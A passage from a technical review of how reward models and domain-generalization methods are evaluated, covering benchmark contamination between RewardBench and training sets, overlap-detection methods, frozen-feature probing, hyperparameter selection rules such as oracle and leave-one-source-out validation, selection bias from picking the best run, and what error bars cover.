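| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

For the cleaned version, they removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data. HelpSteer2 may be one of the remaining sources, since Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a 65-row dataset named "helpsteer2-rewardbench-contamination". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) calls the benchmark score of a model trained on the cleaned version "decontaminated", which overstates how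 clean the data are. It also notes that the developers of INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, derived their training data from this version. Any overlap the cleaning missed could therefore have passed to a second reward model.

Removing matches from the training data did not lower the scores. After retraining, the RewardBench average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for Liu and colleagues' smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Removing the remaining matches changed almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. This is plausible because the overlap was in the prompts. Llama had written the Magpie answers and ArmoRM had labelled them, so the training data did not necessarily contain RewardBench's labels.

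Malik and colleagues tested the same four models on RewardBench 2, where about 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with real users. The models trained on the first version scored slightly higher, 73.1 against 71.7 and 75.8 against 75.3. If overlap had inflated their scores, they should have led on the old benchmark and lost that lead on the new one. The opposite happened, although gaps this small could be noise. These results therefore provide no evidence that the overlap, though real, raised any model's score.

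### What overlap checks find and miss

The simplest check looks for prompts that are identical once differences in capitalization and punctuation are removed. It produces few false alarms, but it misses prompts that differ by even one word. Most teams therefore look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Lambert's script flags a training prompt if it shares any run of 7 to 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A stock phrase such as "write a Python function that takes a list and returns the" can therefore link two unrelated tasks. The script's default settings also ignore single-character words, so two equations that differ only in their digits or variable names look the same. Some of the 5,402 flagged prompts may be false alarms, which would help explain why removing them did not lower scores.

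*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reduces false alarms by also requiring the two prompts to share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named entity. Its authors removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts under this rule. But a stricter rule does not help detect rewording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, uses a search for shared runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that this search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. The highest overlap rate in its training data, 0.026% of documents, therefore covers only nearly verbatim copies. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, adds that an n-gram check can miss a multiple-choice question if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)".

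Embedding checks compare texts by meaning, so they can find paraphrases, but they can also flag texts that only share a subject. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that similarity between texts about computer security is high by default, which can inflate estimates of contamination. No single threshold can solve this problem without creating another, because raising it would miss real copies. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), a study of training data for reasoning models, found questions converted to multiple choice that had nearly identical content to the originals but a similarity of only about 80%.

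*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure that combines these checks. The procedure divides each text into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and finds the most similar pair of windows. If their similarity is at least 0.75, or if the training text contains at least half of the benchmark question's n-grams, a language model judges whether the match is serious enough to justify removal. The similarity scores use only the prompt or the user's turn, so the same procedure would miss copied answers or labels in preference data unless the prompts also matched.

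Researchers can also trace where a dataset came from instead of comparing texts. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) follows contamination from one dataset to the next and reports that Caco-1.3M inherited a contamination rate of 37.95% from its sources. *OpenDataArena* (2025) used the same approach to find a training set for coding models that explicitly includes a version of the benchmark LiveCodeBench. These examples come from reasoning data, but tracing would be especially useful for preference data because the records can also show which models wrote the answers and who labelled them. However, tracing depends on complete records, and no record would have revealed the overlap between Magpie Ultra and RewardBench, because nobody knew that Llama would reproduce those prompts.

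### When the training data are secret

Outsiders cannot run any of these checks if the developer keeps the training data private. Chang and colleagues took their reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers did not release its preference pairs. Wang therefore looked for indirect signs of contamination. In one part of the benchmark JudgeBench, 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that does not affect which answer is correct.

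The accuracy of the version trained on the most data, 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% on the original questions to 66.9% on the altered ones, a net loss of 21 questions. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. One of them, trained from the same base model on 14 million fewer pairs, scored lower than the 40-million-pair version on the original questions but higher on the altered ones, at 70.1%. The 40-million-pair version seems to have learned something about the format of these questions from the extra data. Wang treats contamination as possible but unproven, since other data in a similar format could have produced the same behavior.

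Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) raise a similar suspicion about Google's Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest closed models. In *D&A*, they use vision-language models to score recordings of robots. The model first describes the recording without knowing the robot's goal, and only then assesses progress. They compared this two-step technique with a single direct prompt on 54 recordings that they made themselves and on RBM-EVAL-OOD, a benchmark from the developers of another robot reward model, Robometer. With Gemini 4 Argon, the two-step technique helped considerably on the new recordings but not on RBM-EVAL-OOD.

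Memmel and colleagues hypothesize that Google trained Argon on RBM-EVAL-OOD, and point out that Google advertises the model for judging robots' progress. They have no direct evidence about the training data, and Argon may instead have handled the benchmark well enough that the extra step added nothing. Its score with the two-step technique, 0.734 compared with 0.714 for GPT-6 Astra, is consistent with either explanation. The "OOD" in the benchmark's name does not show that the data were new to Argon, because a benchmark's developers cannot know what other companies will train on. Memmel and colleagues have now published their own recordings, so future models may be trained on those too.

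### Measuring what pretraining contributes

Even if the preference data are clean, a reward model starts from a language model trained on much of the web. Research on image classification offers a way to measure how much such pretraining contributes. Domain generalization experiments usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether accuracy on the supposedly unseen source came from the training sources or from ImageNet.

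They trained each network in two ways on the same data, both with ERM. In linear probing, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new last layer. In fine-tuning, they trained the whole network. Fine-tuning can learn far more from the training sources, so it should do better on the test if performance depends on those sources. If linear probing does equally well, the pretrained features must already have contained almost everything needed for the test.

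The table gives average accuracy on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. For each result, Yu and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

| Network and pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (images without labels) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet with labels | 74.1% | 73.5% |
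| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 (images without labels) | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Training the whole network gained nothing after labelled pretraining, but after pretraining with MoCo, a technique that learns from images alone, it gained 13.9 points for one network and 7.0 for the other. The pattern therefore depends on the pretraining, not the type of network.

Two further experiments link the effect to how closely the test source resembles ImageNet. Yu and colleagues froze one, two and then three of ResNet-50's four blocks, and accuracy on the four test sources they examined rose as they froze more. They also measured the distance between ImageNet and each test source. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, linear probing scored 97.7% on photographs and fine-tuning 97.4%. On sketches, the source furthest from ImageNet, linear probing scored only 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%.

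Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information and recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. The experiments show that pretraining supplied most of the accuracy on some sources. They are less conclusive about leakage, because features learned without labels may be harder for a single layer to use. Fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, as Yu and colleagues discuss, so linear probing could outperform fine-tuning even if the test images did not resemble ImageNet.

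The choice of pretraining also changed which methods looked best. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods under the old protocol and under new ones with MoCo pretraining. Fishr fell from third place to eighth with ResNet-50 and sixth with ViT, while RSC rose from seventh to second with both. SWAD came first every time. Pretraining may not explain every change in rank, because the new protocols also tested each model on two sources at once where the dataset was large enough. This was meant to limit the benefit of choosing settings on the test data.

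### A frozen-feature test for reward models

The same test works for reward models. The researcher freezes the base language model and trains only the linear layer that produces the score. If h(x, y) is the frozen model's representation of the last token and w the weights of the new layer, the score is w · h(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

σ(w · [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)]).

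This is logistic regression on the difference between two fixed lists of numbers. The language model processes each answer only once, so the test takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

Suppose the frozen-feature model scores 76% on an OOD test, the plain baseline 77% and a new method 80%. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss then adds one point to what a linear layer can extract from the base model. The test set may still be useful for choosing a reward model, but it provides poor evidence that fine-tuning on preference pairs teaches something that transfers. If the frozen-feature model scored only 60%, fine-tuning would account for most of the baseline's advantage over guessing.

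The new method's three-point gain needs a similar comparison. A method can improve OOD accuracy by preserving what the base model knew, as GRM aims to do. This benefits anyone who uses the reward model, but the gain may disappear with a base model that knows less about the test domain. Researchers should test for this before attributing the gain to better learning from preferences.

A high frozen-feature score does not prove that the base model has seen the test items, since a model that has learned arithmetic can recognize a wrong sum it has never seen. A low score does not rule out exposure either, because the relevant information may be in a form that a linear layer cannot use. Developers also often start from a chat model, as Liu and colleagues did, and its makers may already have trained it on their own preference data. In that case, the frozen-feature score measures the combined contribution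 of that training and pretraining on the web.

### Comparing methods that start from the same model

If "unseen" means new to the model in every respect, the term has lost its meaning for models pretrained on the web. Nobody can search all of a closed model's pretraining data, and even a new test question will resemble something in it. The same problem affects rankings of finished models. Wang notes that with the same preference data, a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 scored 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench than one built on Qwen3. Llama may have been better suited to the task, or its training data may have included more of the benchmark, and we can't tell which from the scores.

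Researchers can compare two training methods without showing that the test data were absent from pretraining, as long as both methods start from the same base model and use the same preference pairs. Exposure during pretraining may raise both scores, but it does not give either method information that the other lacks. In such a comparison, "out-of-distribution" means that the test source differs from the preference data in known ways, which researchers can check if the preference data are public.

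This reply is right about access to information, but two methods may not use that information equally well. In Yu and colleagues' results on OfficeHome, RSC was one point behind ERM when both started from labelled ImageNet pretraining, and three points ahead when both started from MoCo-v2. The MoCo-v2 comparison also allowed fewer tuning trials, which may have contributed to the reversal. A shared base model therefore makes a comparison fair only for that base model, and researchers who repeat the comparison with other base models should choose ones with different pretraining.

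Heavy exposure to the test data can also hide a real difference between methods. If the base model already recognizes the better answer in 95% of test pairs, two methods have only five points left to gain, and a better way of learning from preferences may look useless. Newly written test pairs avoid this only while they stay out of training data. Once the pairs are published, later base models may train on them, so a comparison that uses those models has to check for overlap again.

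## Choosing and tuning models without looking at the test set

Test data can influence a reward model even if the model is never trained on it. Researchers have to choose a learning rate, a number of training steps, the strength of any added penalty and often one of several variants of their method. If they choose by test accuracy, they have used the test labels to help build the model. Machine learning researchers usually avoid this by choosing with a validation set from the same source as the test set. A test of generalization rules out such a set, because researchers aren't supposed to have labels from the new source yet. They have to choose using other evidence, and which evidence they use can change which method scores best.

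### The DomainBed study

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some papers on image classifiers used poorly understood heuristics to choose hyperparameters, while others did not explain their choices. It introduced DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The first release contained ERM and eight specialized algorithms, including IRM and CORAL, which makes the averages and covariances of the learned features match across sources. Its seven datasets included PACS, OfficeHome, Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera locations.

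In each experiment, the researchers hid one source and trained on the others. They drew 20 random configurations for every algorithm and hidden source, then repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Most papers at the time fixed the settings and repeated only the training, which doesn't account for the chance that a method can win because its random search happened to find a good configuration.

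ERM, tuned this way, beat the best published result on each of the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. It reached 85.7% on PACS, where the best published result was 84.5%, and 67.5% on OfficeHome, where it was 65.5%. They credit a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, and point out that other methods might gain from the same improvements. The comparison under equal conditions is therefore more informative. In that comparison, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and the best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by as much as one percentage point under any of the three selection rules they tried.

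### Three selection rules and their assumptions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply all three rules to the same 20 configurations. They split each source into 80% for training or final evaluation and 20% for selection.

Under training-domain validation, the researcher pools the 20% portions of the training sources, measures each trained model's accuracy on the pool and keeps the best model. This needs no extra training, but it assumes that the test source is similar enough to the training sources for the same configuration to do well on both.

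Leave-one-source-out validation imitates the final test by evaluating models on sources they were not trained on. With three training sources, the researcher trains three models per configuration, each on two of the sources, and tests each model on the remaining one. The researcher then selects the configuration with the highest average score and retrains it on all three sources. This method assumes that the training and test sources come from the same population of sources, so that the shifts among the training sources are typical of the shift to the test source. It also assumes that the best settings for two sources are still good for three.

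Oracle selection uses the 20% portion of the test source, with its labels. It requires no assumption about how the sources are related, but it uses information that is supposed to be held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark and include it to see how much selection could improve. They limited it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration, and considered only the last checkpoint of each run, so the oracle result is not an upper bound. On OfficeHome, ERM scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with training-domain validation.

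"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the method should supply the rule. A robustness penalty is of little use to someone without test labels if they need those labels to set its strength.

### How the rule changes the ranking

| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
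|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-source-out validation | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM scores a point lower than ERM under training-domain validation and 0.3 points higher under oracle selection. This reversal is entirely due to Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.1 points lower than ERM under training-domain validation and 1.8 points lower under oracle selection.

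Test labels help so much on Colored MNIST because of how the dataset is built. Colour predicts the label correctly in 90% of images in one source, 80% in another and 10% in the third. The digit's shape predicts it correctly in 75% of images in every source. When the third source is held out, colour is the better predictor in all the data the researcher has, so validation favours models that rely on colour. The researcher needs labels from the third source to see that a model relying on shape would do better there. IRM can produce such a model if its penalty has the right strength, but the researcher can't find that strength from validation accuracy on the training sources.

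Leave-one-source-out validation did even worse on this dataset, probably for a related reason. When the reversed source is one of two training sources, each inner model learns a colour rule from one source and is wrong most of the time on the other. A configuration that learns almost nothing scores about 50%, so it gets selected. Guessing on two of the hidden sources and following colour on the third would average 37%, close to ERM's 34.2%. On the other six datasets, leave-one-source-out validation lowered ERM's accuracy by only 0.8 points compared with training-domain validation.

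IRM's 70.2% under oracle selection is evidence that the method can find a stable feature. A user without test labels could expect the 51.8% it reached under training-domain validation. A paper may report both results, provided it does not compare its own method's oracle result with a baseline's non-oracle result.

### How much the test labels give away

Yu and colleagues measured the advantage of oracle selection directly. They used NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. They trained ERM on three contexts and tested it on the other three. They chose the configuration in two ways, using either validation data from the training contexts or test accuracy, and called the resulting difference in test accuracy "leakage".

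The leakage was 1.26 points when choosing a configuration separately for each test context, 0.84 when one configuration had to serve two contexts, and 0.72 when it had to serve three. With the training and test contexts swapped, sharing a configuration reduced the leakage from 0.49 to 0.10. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with six visual styles, it fell from 0.82 to 0.53 in one direction and from 0.07 to 0.04 in the other. The leakage is small, but many of the differences between methods in DomainBed are smaller.

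Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on more than one source, which makes leakage harder because a configuration that happens to suit one source may not suit the others. They also describe a form of leakage that no selection rule prevents. A researcher can use test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters and then run a proper search within that range. The paper will report a search that did not use the test source. Default settings copied from earlier papers can carry the same information if they were chosen using the same benchmark.

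### Re-runs and disputes since 2020

ERM's near-tie with the specialized methods of 2020 has mostly held up, but some newer methods do better. Yu and colleagues found that SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, beat ERM by 3.3 points with one self-supervised network and 2.0 with another. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved the baseline itself. Longer training, better initial weights, weight averaging and a final round of training on the validation data raised ERM's average on five datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%. SWAD had reached 66.9%, and SWAD combined with another method, MIRO, had reached 68.1%.

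An unknown part of the lead over SWAD comes from better initial weights, so the methods were not compared on equal terms. It is fairer to compare how much the same method adds to each baseline. DIWA, which averages the weights of several training runs, raised the old ERM average by 3.8 points and the ERM++ average by 0.4. MIRO raised them by 1.7 and 0.5. Simpler changes could therefore have achieved much of what these methods added to a weak baseline. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that even recent methods struggle on images that pretraining had not already matched to the right label.

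The largest recent re-run, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026), is from another field. It reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. None of the twelve alternatives it tested to ERM's training objective was significantly better overall, either on new datasets or on new phone positions. Some combinations of an objective, a pretraining technique and an architecture change did better, by up to 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 on new positions.

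The reported gains from combining components should be discounted somewhat. Napoli and Borin chose hyperparameters without test data, but they ranked the 260 possible combinations by test accuracy and reported the top ten. Because there are also many more possible pairs than single components, the best ten pairs would look better than the best ten single components even if combining them had no effect.

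They also measured how much accuracy is lost when choosing a checkpoint. For the top combinations of all three components, checkpoints chosen on the training sources beat plain ERM by 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 points on new positions. The best checkpoints from the same runs, chosen by test accuracy, beat it by 4.3 and 7.6 points. Validation on the training sources therefore recovered 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions. The true shares are probably higher, because selection by test accuracy took the best of 100 checkpoints on the same data used to score it, which inflates the possible gain.

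Researchers still disagree about whether oracle selection is acceptable. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both selection rules and argues that oracle selection is more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on some target data.

### Attempts at a better rule

One response to the Colored MNIST problem is to change the validation data. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a network to recognize which source an image came from, given the image's label. In Colored MNIST, the network mostly learns features that describe colour, because colour is what changes between the sources. They then match each validation image with one that has similar features but the opposite label. Colour no longer predicts the label in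 the resulting set, so a model that relies on colour scores no better than chance.

They balanced the training batches in the same way and trained with ERM. Without using test labels, they averaged 71.2% on Colored MNIST, slightly above IRM's oracle result. The balanced training probably accounts for some of the gain. The technique also requires the misleading cue to vary among the training sources. If colour had predicted the label equally well in both sources, the network could not have learned that colour was the cue to balance.

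Other researchers alter the validation images artificially. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) does this for the case of one training source, where leave-one-source-out validation is impossible. On one version of PACS, choosing among the paper's method variants by ordinary validation gave 51.8% test accuracy, while choosing by test data gave 66.2%. Validating on altered copies of the training images helped most in choosing settings that control robustness, such as the weight of a loss that encourages attention to shape.

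In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested leave-one-source-out validation more strictly than most. Zaveri trained 64 configurations for each test source in the OfficeHome and VLCS datasets, then used all the test results to design a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation accuracy. Among these, it picks the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out sources after subtracting the standard deviation across sources. Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to two datasets not used to design it.

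The rule scored 0.097 percentage points higher than plain pooled validation on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five test sources and worse on nine. The interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm, so the study does not establish that the two rules are equally good, but it gives little reason to do the additional training runs. On the two design datasets, pooled validation chose configurations that averaged 0.94 points below the best one measured, compared with 2.06 points for the simple leave-one-source-out average.

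Designing a selection rule is itself a kind of selection. Zaveri compared ten rules by choosing the best on three datasets and applying it to the fourth. On average, the chosen rules did 0.425 points worse than pooled validation. A researcher who tried all ten on one benchmark and reported only the best could easily have claimed an improvement.

### The bias from picking the best

Test labels can help in two ways. They carry information about the new source, such as that colour has reversed, and they let the researcher pick whichever model got lucky on the particular test items. The gain from luck disappears on new items from the same source, and its expected size is easy to calculate.

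Suppose n candidates all have the same true accuracy a. Each measured accuracy differs from a by a random error, roughly normal with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will on average be

a + m_n σ,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20.

In practice, the errors are correlated because all candidates face the same items. Let ρ be the correlation. Each error then consists of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero. The expected bias comes only from the individual parts:

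bias = m_n σ √(1 − ρ).

For a reward model with 75% accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, the standard error σ is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.37 points. The best of 20 equally good candidates would score about 2.6 points too high if their errors were independent, and about 1.1 points too high if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. If the researcher reports that second score next to a baseline trained once, the new method seems to lead by 1.1 points even when the two are equally good.

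Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, the bias is m_n s² / √(τ² + s²), where s = σ√(1 − ρ) is 0.61 points in the example. If τ is 1.5 points, the winner of 20 has a true accuracy 2.6 points above the average candidate's and a score only 0.4 points too high. The bias matters most when the candidates are nearly equal or the test is small.

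*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same dependence in reinforcement learning, where the bias grows with the number of hyperparameter settings and shrinks with the number of runs per setting. According to the paper, results are especially optimistic for algorithms with many hyperparameters.

In large experiments, tuning on the test set does raise scores, but often only slightly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each search they drew 30 configurations and chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. The gain from test tuning was significant on every benchmark, but often smaller than other sources of noise. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the models barely changed.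 They still call it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data.

This reassurance does not extend to tests of generalization. Fregonara and colleagues drew validation and test data from the same distribution, so selecting on the test labels could exploit chance but not information about a shift. In DomainBed, oracle selection uses different images from the final evaluation, which removes most of the advantage from chance but keeps the information about the shift. IRM and ERM both had oracle selection in DomainBed, and their order still changed.

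### Unequal tuning budgets

A method can also gain an unfair advantage without test labels if its inventors try more configurations for it than for the baseline. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) lists search values for its method that make 240 combinations per dataset, while the standard DomainBed search has 20 random trials. To save computation, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) fixes the learning rate and other shared settings at default values and tunes only the settings specific to its own method. The defaults may suit one method better than another. *Moment Alignment* gives every algorithm five configurations with three runs each, and acknowledges that this may be too few for any of them to reach its full potential.

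Equal budgets do not guarantee a single answer, because the better method can depend on the budget. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting a curve of expected validation performance, which is the best validation score a researcher should expect after n random trials. It does not require repeating the search for each n. If B trials have scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_B, the estimate is

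Σ vᵢ [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ],

summed over i from 1 to B. The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the B available.

Suppose five trials of a plain baseline score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and five trials of a new method score 60, 64, 70, 74 and 76.

| Trials allowed | Plain baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
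| 3 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

The baseline performs better with one or two trials, and the new method performs better with three or more. With five trials each, the new method leads by 1.4 points. If the new method gets five trials and the baseline gets only one, the lead grows to 3.0 points, of which 1.6 come from the unequal budget.

To test generalization, the curve should show the OOD accuracy of the chosen model, which can fall as the number of trials grows even though the best validation score cannot. The researcher should draw n trials, choose one of them by the declared selection rule, record its OOD accuracy, and average over many draws. A downward slope would mean that more tuning lowers OOD accuracy. The curve covers only the trials that a paper reports, so it cannot correct for earlier experiments that narrowed the search.

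### Choosing settings for a reward model

The same problem arises with reward models whenever a method has a setting that the plain baseline lacks. For example, *APLOT* (2025) reports that its reward model loses accuracy when a coefficient in its loss is too high or too low. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses identical hyperparameters for its new loss and the ordinary one, and supports this choice with a sensitivity analysis. However, identical settings can still give one loss an advantage, because two losses may work best at different learning rates.

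The simplest rule for choosing a reward model is ID validation, which selects for accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data. It corresponds to training-domain validation and has the same weakness. In the earlier example of answer length, it would choose the length rule, which is 80% accurate, over the judge of content, which is 75% accurate. The weakness is worse for methods that give up some accuracy on familiar data for robustness. On data like the original RewardBench items, ID validation would set the strength of Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty to zero.

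Balancing the validation set can help if the researcher knows the likely cue. Weighting the held-out pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time lowers the length rule's accuracy to 50%. The model that judges content stays at 75% if it is equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer wins. Balancing length does not correct for cues that the researcher hasn't identified.

Leave-one-source-out validation can expose such cues if they vary across the available sources. With four preference sources and 20 configurations, it takes 80 training runs plus a final one on all the data, compared with 20 runs for ID validation. Screening the 20 by ID accuracy and testing only the best five on held-out sources lowers the total to 41, but may discard the most robust configurations. The sources also have to be really separate. Holding out Nectar while training on UltraFeedback, for example,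 would be a weak test of generalization.

Preference shift is also a problem for leave-one-source-out validation. If the sources come from annotators with opposite tastes, this method may favour a configuration that learns neither taste, much as it seems to have favoured guessing on Colored MNIST. Before using it, a researcher should check whether the sources would label the same pairs alike. If their labels would differ, the average score over held-out sources reflects both failures of generalization and disagreements about what is better.

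Using a separate OOD development set takes less compute. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) defines this kind of validation as using data that follow neither the training distribution nor the test distribution. The researcher trains each configuration once, chooses by accuracy on the development set and opens the test set only at the end. This assumes that whatever helps with one shift helps with the other, but results on development data full of new subjects may be no guide to how a model handles a reversed length preference. The development data must also be distinct from the test data. If the two benchmarks share prompts or annotators, choosing on the development set partly amounts to choosing on the test set.

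*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) takes a related approach for images. It sets its two coefficients by validation accuracy on PACS and keeps them fixed for all datasets and architectures, partly because heavy tuning may bias results on these benchmarks. Fixing the coefficients may lower accuracy somewhat on each dataset, but it leaves much less room for settings that suit only one of them.

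Limited oracle queries are the last option. The researcher divides the labelled test pairs into two parts, chooses on one and reports accuracy on the other, along with the number of configurations tried. *Poolwise* (2026) chooses reward models and settings on one fold of its data, evaluates them on the other, then swaps the folds and combines the held-out results. The split removes the luck described above, but the choice still uses information about the test source, so the result remains an oracle result.

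Small oracle sets are also unreliable. With 200 labelled pairs, 75% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.8, the measured difference between two configurations has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If one is truly a point better, the other will still score higher about 30% of the time. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes labelling a small number of pairs, chosen where reward models disagree most. Each label is then more useful for ranking, because pairs on which two models agree can't be used to tell which is more accurate. But accuracy on the chosen pairs is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones.

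### Public leaderboards as selection by a whole field

A team may test on a benchmark only once and still benefit from other teams' earlier tests. Researchers build on the methods that scored well, drop those that did not, and copy the leaders' settings. Over several years, the field as a whole tunes on the test set, even if the protocol in every paper is sound.

Under the formula for the best of n, the bias from luck alone should grow slowly with the number of candidates. The factor m_n rises from 1.87 for 20 candidates to only 3.24 for 1,000. In the example with 1,000 test pairs and a correlation of 0.8, this raises the bias from 1.1 to 2.0 points. But the formula assumes that the candidates do not depend on earlier scores. Teams that see the scores and adjust their next submission can fit the test items faster, which is why theoretical work predicts measurable overfitting when a test set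 is reused for a long time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention one defence from that literature, adding random noise to each accuracy before reporting it.

Evidence from image classification is mostly reassuring. Fregonara and colleagues describe studies that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to small differences in the data, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a less reassuring case, in which one model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

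If a reward-model benchmark contains a consistent quirk, such as the LaTeX boxes in RewardBench's mathematics items, researchers who select models by score will favour those that exploit it. A larger test set with the same quirk would favour them just as much. These replications could not detect this problem, because new items built by the same procedure would reproduce the old ranking and make it look sound. Only a benchmark with differently constructed items would reveal it, and researchers will start selecting models on that benchmark too once they report scores on it.

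### When developers can label some target data

The argument in *Moment Alignment* is persuasive. A company that plans to use a reward model on legal questions can pay lawyers to compare a few hundred pairs of answers, and it would be careless not to. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say of their own datasets that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would label some. Choosing a reward model with such labels is legitimate and often the best thing a developer can do.

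Tuning on labelled pairs from the target source tests adaptation. A developer with 500 such pairs can use them to choose among configurations, but could also add some of them to the training data of the plain baseline. A robustness method that needs the labels for tuning should therefore have to beat that baseline with the same labels. A paper should also state how many labels the method used, since a method that needs 50 is more useful than one that needs 5,000.

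Target labels also go out of date as reinforcement learning changes the answers being scored. Labels on the starting model's answers help developers choose a reward model for the beginning of training, but they are less informative about later answers. Even a developer with a labelling budget therefore has to rely partly on generalization that no target label has tested.

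## How much of a measured difference is noise

Even if a researcher keeps the test data out of training and tuning, a two-point gain over the plain baseline may come from a lucky training run or the particular pairs in the test set rather than from the new method. Papers often report an error bar to settle this, but each kind covers only some of the reasons a score could have come out differently.

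### What an error bar covers

A measured difference depends partly on chance. The test items are a sample of those the researcher could have collected, and the split decides which pairs go into training and which into the test. The training seed sets the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the data. A random hyperparameter search may miss a good configuration, and other annotators might have labelled some pairs differently.

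| Error bar | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error over test items | Test items | Training run, search |
| Spread over training seeds | Initial weights, data order | Test items, training pairs, search |
| Spread over decoding seeds | The text a judge writes | The trained judge, test items |
| Spread over random splits | Training pairs, test items | Data source |
| Spread over repeats of a whole study | Search, seed, split | Data sources |
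| Spread over test datasets | The shift | Training run, search |

Random labelling mistakes add to the noise from test items, but none of these error bars reveals a mistake that annotators make consistently.

A ± sign can refer to any row of the table. In the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, accuracy on translated answers is 65.7% ± 0.5%. The 0.5 is the standard deviation across French, Spanish and German, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with other summaries or another training run.

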